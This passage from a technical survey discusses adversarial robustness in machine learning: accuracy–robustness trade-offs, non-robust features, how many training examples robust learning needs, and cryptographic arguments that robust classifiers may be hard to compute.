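Their main result extends the theory from counting errors to other losses. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. In the sample with ten close pairs, the best classifier gives each label a probability of ½ at the disputed points. Each of the 20 inputs in those pairs then has a loss of ln 2, and the average over all 200 inputs is 0.069. The minimum error rate implies only that the average cross-entropy is at least 0.05, so the direct calculation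 gives a tighter lower bound on the adversarial training loss.

García Trillos and García Trillos also give a formula for the best classifier under cross-entropy. For a finite sample, they first solve a convex optimisation problem to find φ(x), which is minus the best classifier's loss on each input x. The classifier's probability for each class at a given point is the largest exp(φ(x)) among that class's inputs within ε of the point, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At a disputed point in the example, both probabilities are ½.

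### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which high accuracy rules out robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

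A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of many predicts it very well. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature so that their joint distribution exactly matches that of the opposite class. This budget is far too small to change the sign of the first feature.

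For any budget of at least 2η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ·p/(1 − p).

To see why, consider inputs on which the first feature points to one label and the weak features to the other. Without an adversary, this happens in 5% of cases, namely when the first feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford to side with the first feature in at most a fifth of them. After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label, so the conflict arises whenever the first feature is right, which is 95% of the time. The classifier still sides with the first feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. (Making mistakes when the features agree would not help it, because such mistakes cost more standard accuracy than they gain in robust accuracy.)

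A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. One that uses only the first feature gets 95% on both. The minimum robust risk in this task is therefore 5%, and a classifier can reach it only by giving up almost 5 percentage points of standard accuracy.

Ordinary training produces classifiers that rely on the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues show that, with a slightly larger η and p no more than 0.975, a standard linear method reaches over 99% accuracy but less than 1% under attack. The same method uses only the first feature when trained on adversarial examples.

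They also measured the loss of accuracy in real networks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network was 92.2% accurate on clean images and had almost no robust accuracy at any budget in this table:

| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

On MNIST, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much less, and not at all at a perturbation budget of 0.1. With few training images, it improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but with more images the improvement shrank and then became a loss. This pattern fits a trade-off in the task, since a loss caused only by a shortage of data should shrink as the data grow. But real networks could also lose accuracy because adversarial training finds a poor solution, which the experiment does not rule out.

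### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographs contain features like the weak ones in this construction. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an adversary can remove or reverse that correlation within the budget.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on image classifiers. The researchers chose a new label for each training image and made a small adversarial change that led an ordinary network to give the image that label. They stored the altered image under the new label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

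| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible animal will call real dogs cats. A network can classify real photographs correctly only if it learns from the small perturbations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

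In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in the same way. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with some robustness on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

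The experiments also suggest that an attack on one network often works on another because networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the perturbed, relabelled images were also the most vulnerable to attacks made for the original network.

### Disputes over the non-robust features

Several research groups published comments on these findings in *Distill* in 2019. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the results. Some of the comments narrowed the conclusions. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify. Some adversarial examples therefore do not use predictive features. Gabriel Goh found that,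 when the new labels are random, traces of robust features account for a small part of the accuracy.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how much information non-robust features carry. They built sets of robust and non-robust images by the internal-layer method and trained networks on them, both with labels and with methods that need none, such as filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise from it. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier using what each network had learned, as a share of its accuracy when the network was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The lowest share for any method was 79% with robust features but only 31% with non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

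Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But a shortcut that predicts the labels of new photographs still improves accuracy, which is enough to support the argument for a trade-off. Their other finding is stronger evidence against the original account. A network trained in the ordinary way on the supposedly robust images had only about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so removing fragile features from the training images was not enough to make the network robust.

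In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share directions in its internal space. Ordinary inputs activate few features, so the features seldom interfere with one another. But an adversary can activate many features slightly, and the combined interference can switch on a feature that should be off. On this account, a network can learn from mislabelled adversarial images because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful for real images.

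Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes models vulnerable, using small models that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. When they made the features rarer in the data, the models used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it, so the evidence that it causes vulnerability there is weaker. If they are right, robustness reduces accuracy because it uses up the network's capacity, and the loss of accuracy need not be inherent in the task.

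### Separated classes

Yang and colleagues call the trade-off "not intrinsic" to image classification, and the formula for minimum robust risk supports their reasoning. If inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, D_ε is 1 and the minimum is zero. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, the trade-off likewise depends on the first feature sometimes being wrong. If p = 1, a classifier that uses only this feature is perfectly accurate and robust.

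The trade-off also weakens well before p reaches 1, because the theorem restricts only classifiers that are more accurate than the first feature alone. With p = 0.999, it places no limit on the robust accuracy of a classifier with 99% standard accuracy. For the same mechanism to explain the whole loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best robust classifier would have to misclassify about 20% of clean photographs. Human errors on perturbed images are one guide to whether 20% is plausible.

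Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when adversarial training removes those features. In an example from Ilyas and colleagues, many classifiers are perfectly accurate on the data. Ordinary training picks a non-robust one, but adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Useful but fragile features therefore create a trade-off only if the robust features can't provide the same accuracy.

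If two classes are equally common and the minimum robust risk is 5%, some coupling must pair a tenth of each class with inputs from the other class within 2ε. Yang and colleagues found no such close pairs in their cleaned datasets at the usual perturbation budgets, but this does not determine the minimum robust risk for the full distribution.

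## The case that robust classifiers need more training data

A training set can be large enough to identify an accurate classifier but too small to identify a robust one. On some simple distributions, one example is enough for accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows with the square root of the dimension. But when a learner must work on every possible distribution, two papers from 2026 prove that robustness needs no more examples than ordinary accuracy, up to a constant factor.

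### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, as in the first worked example, but with an ℓ∞ budget ε. The inputs have n coordinates and θ has length √n, so a typical coordinate of θ has size about 1. The noise σ is a constant times n^(1/4).

As before, the learner averages the training inputs after reversing the sign of one class. It uses the average as its weights w and classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum of its coordinates. With a single training example, w is θ plus noise several times larger than θ in every coordinate. On a clean input, θ contributes about n to the sum. The noise terms have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a total of order σ²√n. The rule is therefore accurate as long as σ² is small compared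 with √n, which is why Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow like n^(1/4).

An adversary prevents the cancellation. Moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the sum by ε times the total absolute value of the weights, which noise increases. Averaging m examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√m. For small ε, the contribution from θ exceeds the reduction caused by the attack only when m is greater than about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² is of order √n, the number of examples needed is of order ε²√n.

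For example, let n be 3,072, draw each coordinate of θ from the standard normal distribution, and set σ to 4.83, so that one training example gives a standard risk of 1%. A budget of 0.5 is about a tenth of the noise in each coordinate.

| Training examples | Standard risk | Robust risk at ℓ∞ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 6 in a million | 57% |
| 8 | 3 in a billion | 11% |
| 14 | 1 in a trillion | 0.7% |

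With unlimited data, the robust risk would be about 3 in a trillion, so nearly all of the robust risk in the table comes from a shortage of data. With 150,528 coordinates, and σ again set so that training on one example gives a 1% standard risk, a 1% robust risk requires 49 examples.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that a better learner than averaging could reduce the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor. For budgets up to ¼, averaging reaches a 1% robust risk with order ε²√n examples, and no learner does appreciably better than guessing with fewer than order ε²√n/log n.

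In the proof of the lower bound, the uncertainty about θ that remains after m training examples is Gaussian, centred on some estimate v. As far as the learner can tell, new members of one class are therefore Gaussian around v and new members of the other are Gaussian around −v, with the same spread. If no coordinate of v is larger than ε in magnitude, the adversary can subtract v from every member of the first class and add it to every member of the second. Both classes then look identical, and any classifier is wrong half the time. The adversary needs only the training data to choose these two perturbations, and they work against every learning algorithm.

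The coordinates of v are normal with variance m/(σ² + m). The logarithm enters because the adversary has to cancel all of them, including the largest, and it weakens the result considerably in practice. With 150,528 coordinates and a budget of 0.5, the bound implies a robust risk of at least 50% after one example and about 25% after two, but it guarantees nothing after three. With 3,072 coordinates, it guarantees nothing even after one. The √n law therefore describes how the data requirement grows, but is a poor guide to how much data is needed for images.

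The lower bound also averages over all directions of θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a learner with prior knowledge of the right direction could need less data, and that real images may have less noise than the data in the model.

### When the extra cost disappears

When the coordinates are bits instead of Gaussian, a nonlinear classifier can avoid the need for extra data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each class has a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the two lists are opposite in every position. Each coordinate of an input matches its class's list with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order n^(−1/4). One example is again enough for a standard risk of 1%, and linear classifiers again need up to order √n examples for robustness, ignoring logarithmic factors. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so one example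 is enough for robustness as well.

MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The amount of extra data needed for robustness therefore depends on the data distribution and the form of the classifier, and two tasks that are equally easy without an adversary can require very different amounts of data with one.

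Results from 2018 on photographs are consistent with a shortage of training data. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 fitted the training images under attack, but correctly classified only 47% of new images under attack, compared with 87% of clean ones. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

### Examples without labels

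Most of the extra examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for the same Gaussian model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, using a procedure called self-training. Self-training builds a rough classifier from a few labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for a large unlabelled set, and then averages the unlabelled examples using those labels.

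Wrong guesses do little harm because they shorten the average vector without changing its direction. If a third of the guesses are wrong, the contributions of θ partly cancel and the average is θ/3 plus noise. The noise shrinks as the unlabelled set grows, so the average's direction approaches that of θ. At this error rate, matching the accuracy of correctly labelled data takes about nine times as many examples. In the 3,072-coordinate case, a classifier trained on one labelled example guesses 99% of labels correctly, and about 14 unlabelled examples then reduce the robust risk to 1%.

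Carmon and colleagues' proof requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as their corresponding bound for labelled ones, but both numbers depend on ε and n in the same way. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also proves that order ε²√n unlabelled examples suffice, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a Gaussian mixture.

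Irrelevant examples sharply increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. If only a tenth of the unlabelled set is informative about the classes, the learner needs ten times as many relevant examples, and so a hundred times as many examples in total.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training data, taken from the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. With robust training, accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reached 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the same type of training on the labelled images alone. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the extra data improved accuracy under attack only when combined with robust training.

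Carmon and colleagues tested whether extra training images improve robustness without their labels. They removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images, and training on them still improved accuracy under attack by 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

### A simple class that defeats every proper learner

The Gaussian results concern one family of distributions. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard framework for worst-case guarantees, instead fixes a class of classifiers and allows any distribution. The number of examples needed then depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, order d/α examples are sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, for a standard risk of α. Choosing any classifier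 in the class that fits the training set achieves this risk with at most a logarithmic factor more examples.

Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) is the natural robust counterpart of empirical risk minimisation. The bound of Bubeck and colleagues for a finite list of N classifiers depends on log N. Without an adversary, the VC dimension replaces log N when the class is infinite, so one might expect the same to happen with an adversary.

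Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class with VC dimension 1 and proved that every proper learner fails to learn it robustly. A proper learner, such as robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), has to output a classifier from the class.

Suppose that the learner will receive m examples and that 3m inputs lie so far apart that their balls of radius ε do not overlap. For each choice of m of these inputs, the class contains one classifier, which labels one hidden point in each of the m chosen balls −1 and everything else +1. No two classifiers share a hidden point.

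This class has VC dimension 1. Labelling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that labels both −1 and another that labels only the first −1, but at most one classifier in the class labels any given point −1.

Suppose the data is spread evenly over 2m of the 3m inputs, all with the true label +1. One classifier has all its hidden points around the m inputs that never occur, so its robust risk is zero. The learner sees at most m different inputs. It can choose a classifier with no hidden points near those, but it cannot tell which of the remaining inputs can occur. On average, at least half of its classifier's m hidden points lie near inputs that can occur. This affects at least m/2 of the 2m inputs on average, so the expected robust risk is at least 25%.

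Montasser and colleagues show that more data do not help in general by combining one such construction for every m into a single class that still has VC dimension 1. The standard risk can nevertheless be zero, since the hidden points never occur as data.

The task is still easy for an improper learner, which may output a classifier from outside the class. In the construction for a given m, a majority vote of any three different classifiers labels every point +1, because at most one of the three can be wrong at any point.

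RERM can fail at every sample size only if inputs have infinitely many possible perturbations. If each input has at most k, a single call to RERM is enough with roughly d·log k/α examples. For a digital image with 3,072 values, each of which an adversary may shift by up to 8 of 255 steps, k can be 17^3072 and log k is about 8,700. RERM is therefore still guaranteed to work on such images, but the guarantee requires thousands of times as many examples as the one for ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues show that for some classes no proper learner can avoid a factor of log k. They left open whether any class of neural networks in practical use behaves this way.

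Their own improper learner works for every class with a finite VC dimension d. It trains many robust minimisers in sequence, concentrating on perturbed examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines the minimisers by a vote. It needs on the order of d·d*/α examples, up to logarithms, where d* is the dual VC dimension of the class, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. The dual VC dimension is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class such that, for every possible combination of labels, they give some input that combination.

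The dual VC dimension, d*, can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, where d is the VC dimension, so the 2019 bound could be exponential in d. For example, a class with d = 10 could have d* = 2,047.

### Voting among robust minimisers

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) removed the factor d* from the number of examples. Its learner uses bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains a classifier on each of many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Here each classifier is a robust minimiser. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, order d/α examples are enough for a robust risk of α, as in ordinary learning.

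A single robust minimiser can have vulnerable spots near a constant share of inputs, however large the training sample. But minimisers trained on different samples tend to have them in different places. For a typical input, even the perturbation that fools the most minimisers fools only a small fraction of them, so most still classify the perturbed input correctly.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result in September with a shorter argument. Their learner tosses a fair coin for each of the m training examples to decide whether to keep it, then trains a robust minimiser on the examples it keeps. In its exact form, the learner trains a robust minimiser on each of the 2^m subsets and takes a majority vote.

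Assume that some classifier in the class makes no robust errors on the sample. We can estimate how the vote performs on new data by removing each example in turn, forming the vote from the others, and checking whether it makes a robust error on the removed example. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the total number of errors, q, is at most 60d.

For each removed example i on which the vote errs, there is a perturbed copy zᵢ that the vote misclassifies. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of their minimisers must misclassify zᵢ for the vote to get it wrong. So at least a quarter of all minimisers misclassify zᵢ. Since this holds for each of the q copies, the minimisers misclassify at least q/4 of them on average.

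Some minimisers must therefore be wrong about many copies. Let g be the share of minimisers that are wrong about at least q/5 copies. The average number of errors is then at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. For the average to reach q/4, g must be at least 1/16.

The VC dimension limits how varied these mistakes can be. Each minimiser has an error pattern, the list of copies it gets wrong. There are 2^q conceivable patterns, but by a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d of them when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least a share

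1 / (16·(eq/d)^d)

of all subsets.

But a minimiser trained on a subset that includes example i is correct on every perturbed copy of it, including zᵢ. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit all of the q/5 or more examples whose copies the pattern marks as wrong. The coin tosses leave out that many specified examples with probability at most 2^(−q/5). Comparing the two shares gives

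2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once q is large enough. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,600. In general, the inequality fails whenever q is at least 60d.

An example removed at random from the sample can serve as a new test example, so a vote trained on the remaining m − 1 examples has average robust risk at most 60d/m. To get a bound that holds for nearly every training set, not just on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri train such a vote on each initial segment containing at least about a quarter of the sample, then take a majority vote of the results.

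The proof does not depend on the size of the perturbation budget. It uses only one harmful copy of each example, so it holds whether an input has two possible perturbations or infinitely many.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover classes in which every classifier makes some robust errors. If the best classifier has robust risk R*, on the order of d/α² examples are enough to get the learner within α of R*, again as in ordinary learning. A majority vote is too crude here, so the learner uses held-out examples to choose what share of the minimisers must agree.

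### How many minimisers the vote needs

Training on all 2^m subsets is impractical even for a small sample, but a random selection can replace them. The number of minimisers that Montasser's learner trains is of order d*, the dual VC dimension, plus a term that depends on the desired confidence. So d* still affects the amount of training, but no longer the amount of data.

Montasser proved that a learner cannot avoid this requirement if it can explore the class only by calling RERM. For any VC dimension d and any sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner that makes fewer than d* calls can have a robust risk above 20% with probability at least one third. For d = 10, a learner needs at least 2,047 calls to rule out this failure. Ordinary learning needs only three calls to the corresponding non-robust procedure, followed by a majority vote.

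In Montasser's construction, RERM is unlikely to return the one perfectly robust classifier. If the learner has made fewer than d* calls to RERM, there are two perturbed inputs with opposite true labels such that each classifier it has received gives both inputs the same label. Half of these classifiers may label both inputs +1 and the other half label both −1. No combination of them can distinguish the two inputs, so the learner has to guess and is wrong about half the time.

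Natural classes can be much less demanding. Montasser notes that d* equals d for half-spaces and is at most a polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold units. His bound covers only the number of calls, and a single call may be too hard to compute.

### Worst cases and particular distributions

The 2026 theorems do not contradict Schmidt and colleagues, even though the Gaussian model has a robust linear classifier and linear classifiers have a finite VC dimension. The theorems show only that an adversary does not raise the number of examples needed in the worst case. Linear rules on 3,072 coordinates, with the boundary passing through the origin, have a VC dimension of 3,072. For a risk of 1%, the worst-case guarantee requires on the order of 300,000 examples, with or without an adversary.

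In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs 14, both far fewer than the worst-case figure. An easy distribution can reduce the number of examples needed for accuracy much more than the number needed for robustness. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge this kind of gap on particular distributions.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* finds that, for any training-set size, there are distributions on which a robust classifier exists but no learner can find it from a training set of that size. The theorems are also consistent with this finding. The 2026 results imply that no class with a small VC dimension can contain a robust classifier for all of these distributions. A learner that has to allow for all of them therefore needs a richer class, which requires more data.

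Both strands use the corrupted-instance definition, so the learner has the correct label for every perturbed copy of a training example, which it may not have under the error-region definition.

The theorems guarantee only that the learner comes close to the lowest robust risk in the class. Even the best classifier in the class may be far from robust if the data overlap within the budget, or if the class consists of networks too small to represent a robust rule.

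For large networks, the guarantee is too weak to be of much use on existing datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the bound of 60d/m exceeds 100% once the VC dimension passes 833, and networks with millions of parameters generally have a far higher one. Adversarial training also only approximates RERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting among adversarially trained networks might narrow the robust generalisation gap, including the part that develops when training continues too long, but they leave this open.

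## The case that robust classifiers are too hard to compute

A modest training set can contain enough information to identify a robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can find. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists have built tasks where an accurate but fragile rule is easy to learn and a robust rule exists, yet every efficient learner fails against an adversary with a tiny budget. The bounds on training data don't rule out such tasks, because Hanneke and Shaeiri count examples and Montasser counts calls to RERM, and neither limits how long a single call takes.

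### Algorithms that use only averages

Proving that no efficient algorithm can learn something is very hard, so one approach is to consider only a restricted class of algorithms. A statistical-query algorithm chooses a function h with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of h over each class, to within some error τ, without seeing individual examples. Most standard methods fit this description, including gradient descent, because each step uses a gradient averaged over examples. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T queries.

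Bubeck and colleagues built two classes that such algorithms cannot tell apart. In a small example, a number from class 0 is −1 or 1 with equal probability, while a number from class 1 is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise √3 or −√3 with equal probability. In both classes the average value is 0, the average square is 1 and the average cube is 0, as for a standard normal variable. An algorithm that computes only these averages cannot distinguish the classes, although any two values from different classes are at least 0.7 apart. If each class can take more values, both can match the normal distribution in any number m of such averages, and the gap between the classes then shrinks only like 1/√m.

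The full construction hides these numbers in n dimensions by picking k perpendicular directions at random. Along each of these directions, an input takes a value from its class's list, plus a little noise. In every other direction, both classes are pure Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the directions can classify robustly by checking which list most of the k projections are close to. To change the result, an adversary has to shift many projections at once, which takes a perturbation of order √(k/m). The directions come from a finite set of candidates, so the paper's bound for RERM applies, and order n examples are enough to learn a robust classifier with unlimited computing time.

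A statistical-query algorithm has to find the directions first. There are exponentially many candidate subspaces, nearly perpendicular to one another, and any one query can detect the hidden pattern in only a tiny fraction of them. For the rest, it returns the answer that pure noise would give. The algorithm therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the error tolerance τ is exponentially small.

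At this point the task is hard even without an adversary. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding a coordinate that equals 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. Ordinary training finds a linear rule that uses this coordinate and makes no errors. An adversary with a budget slightly above ρ can erase the difference between the classes in this coordinate, so the learner must again search for hidden directions.

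The robust classifier in this task tolerates only perturbations of somewhat less than √log n, which is small compared with the typical input length of about √n. The theorem also does not cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest neighbours. Bubeck and colleagues expect those to fail too, because an input's distances to the examples have almost the same distribution for each class.

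### A fragile label beside a hidden one

The other way to prove hardness is to assume that some cryptographic problem is hard. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. Class 0 consists of random strings and class 1 consists of the generator's outputs.

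With 500-bit seeds and 1,000-bit outputs, a random string has less than a one in a billion chance of lying within 100 bit flips of any output. A rule that labels a string 1 if it is within 50 flips of an output, and 0 otherwise, is therefore robust to 50 flips. The particular generator used here also has a trapdoor, so someone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can recognise its outputs quickly, but a learner who sees only examples cannot. Appending the label to each string as an extra bit makes the task easy when there is no adversary.

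*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, by Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, points out that the trapdoor works only on intact outputs, so after an attack the classifier has to try undoing every possible set of bit flips. A 1,000-bit string has 167 million sets of up to three flips, and about 3 × 10²³ sets of exactly ten. Whether a faster method exists is an open problem in computational number theory.

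Their own construction avoids the problem with an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after some bits change. It also uses a pseudorandom function F, a program with a secret key that assigns a bit F(x) to every string x. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict F(x) for a new x better than chance. To generate an input with label y, draw a random x and let z be F(x) if y is 0 and the opposite bit if y is 1. The input then has two parts:

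- the label y, as a single plain bit;
- the pair (x, z), in a code that survives flips in up to an eighth of its bits.

A learner can reach perfect accuracy by reading the plain bit. Someone with the key can also classify robustly by ignoring that bit, decoding the second part, computing F(x) and comparing the result with z. An adversary must flip more than an eighth of the code to defeat this classifier. But an adversary can defeat every efficient learner by setting the plain bit to 0, which takes at most one flip. Only someone who can predict F(x) can work out the label from the remaining bits, so the learner does no better than guessing.

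If the key has 256 bits, there are 2²⁵⁶ candidate classifiers, and about 18,000 examples are enough to ensure that any key consistent with every example gives at most 1% robust risk. The learner can therefore have enough data and still have no feasible way to find such a key. The construction requires only that one-way functions exist, which is the weakest assumption cryptographers build on. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

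### When even running the classifier is too hard

In that task, whoever generated the data could solve the learner's problem by giving it the key. Degwekar and colleagues also describe tasks where this would not help, because no efficient robust classifier exists. They replace F with a fixed function g that no efficient program can compute better than chance on random inputs. Almost any function will do, because there are vastly more functions than short programs, so no cryptographic assumption is needed. A robust classifier still exists, but it is essentially an astronomically large table of the values of g.

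Degwekar and colleagues also give a version whose data can be generated efficiently, which answers the objection that nature could not produce the first version's data without computing g. It uses a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that rearranges the strings of a given length. The data source picks x first, then outputs f(x) with a bit that is easy to compute from x but hard to compute from f(x). An efficient process can therefore generate examples that no efficient process can classify robustly. For photographs, though, Degwekar and colleagues note that people seem to be efficient robust classifiers, which suggests that the difficulty is in learning such a classifier.

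Another of their tasks avoids the plain label bit, which may look contrived. Class 0 consists of the codewords of a fixed random linear code, and class 1 consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can work out the code by solving linear equations, then classify perfectly and generate new examples of both classes. If an adversary flips a small share of the bits at random, solving linear equations no longer helps. Telling noisy codewords from random strings is a problem called learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe to be hard. So a learner with complete knowledge of the unperturbed data may still be unable to classify perturbed data in a reasonable time.

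For this task, the difficulty of robust classification depends on how many bits the adversary may flip. If the adversary may flip on the order of √n bits, some codes have a trapdoor that makes robust classification efficient, though a learner cannot find the trapdoor. If the adversary may flip a constant fraction of the bits, the standard conjecture is that no useful trapdoor exists.

### Would hard image tasks give us cryptography?

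Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose some classifier is robustly correct on 90% of inputs, but an efficient procedure can perturb inputs so that no efficient learner is right on more than 60%. The perturbed inputs from the two classes must then have very different distributions, because the robust classifier can tell them apart. Efficient algorithms, however, mostly cannot. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function. Other thresholds also work, such as a limit of 70% for efficient learners on a task where 95% is possible.

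Some tasks would even give a form of public-key encryption. The sender encodes a bit by generating an example of the corresponding class and perturbing it. Only the receiver, who has the robust classifier, can recover the bit.

The authors call this a win-win result, because either we can learn robust classifiers efficiently or we gain new cryptography. They would be very surprised if pictures of everyday objects turned out to encrypt messages. They therefore suggest that, for natural tasks where a robust classifier exists, there is an efficient way to find it that nobody has discovered yet.

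This argument rests on plausibility, because most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist and finding another would not produce a contradiction. The theorem also requires a single perturbing procedure that defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Attacks on image networks usually compute a different change for each network, and Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether cryptography follows when the adversary can tailor its changes to the classifier. This gap is large because tailored attacks are the ones that keep robust error high in practice.

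### When hardness limits the adversary

Hardness can also protect a classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) start from any task with an accurate but vulnerable classifier and attach a digital signature to each input. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The new classifier checks the signature, declines to answer if it is invalid, and otherwise gives the old classifier's label.

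An adversary who alters the original input now needs a valid signature for the altered version, which an efficient adversary cannot feasibly forge. The adversary could instead substitute their own public key, but the input carries the key in an error-correcting code, so replacing it takes too many changes. An adversary with unlimited time can forge the signature by trying every possibility. Because signatures are short, this attack needs only a slightly larger perturbation budget than the attack on the old classifier.

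Garg and colleagues give a different construction for classifiers that must always answer. In this construction, the robust risk is almost zero against efficient adversaries and about 50% against unlimited ones. They also show that any such gap implies that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average.

Photographs do not come with signatures, and gradient searches easily find adversarial examples for ordinary networks. Even in theory, computational hardness does not protect every task. Garg and colleagues cite a result that efficient attacks can find the small perturbations that must exist by concentration of measure for product distributions under Hamming distance.

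### How far natural data resemble these tasks

The hard tasks with an added label coordinate combine a fragile cue that reveals the label with a robust signal that looks like noise to anyone without a secret key. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs also contain fragile cues. It is much less clear that their robust signal is hidden, since people can see the shape of a cat without a secret key. Bubeck and colleagues called a hardness proof for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and added that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

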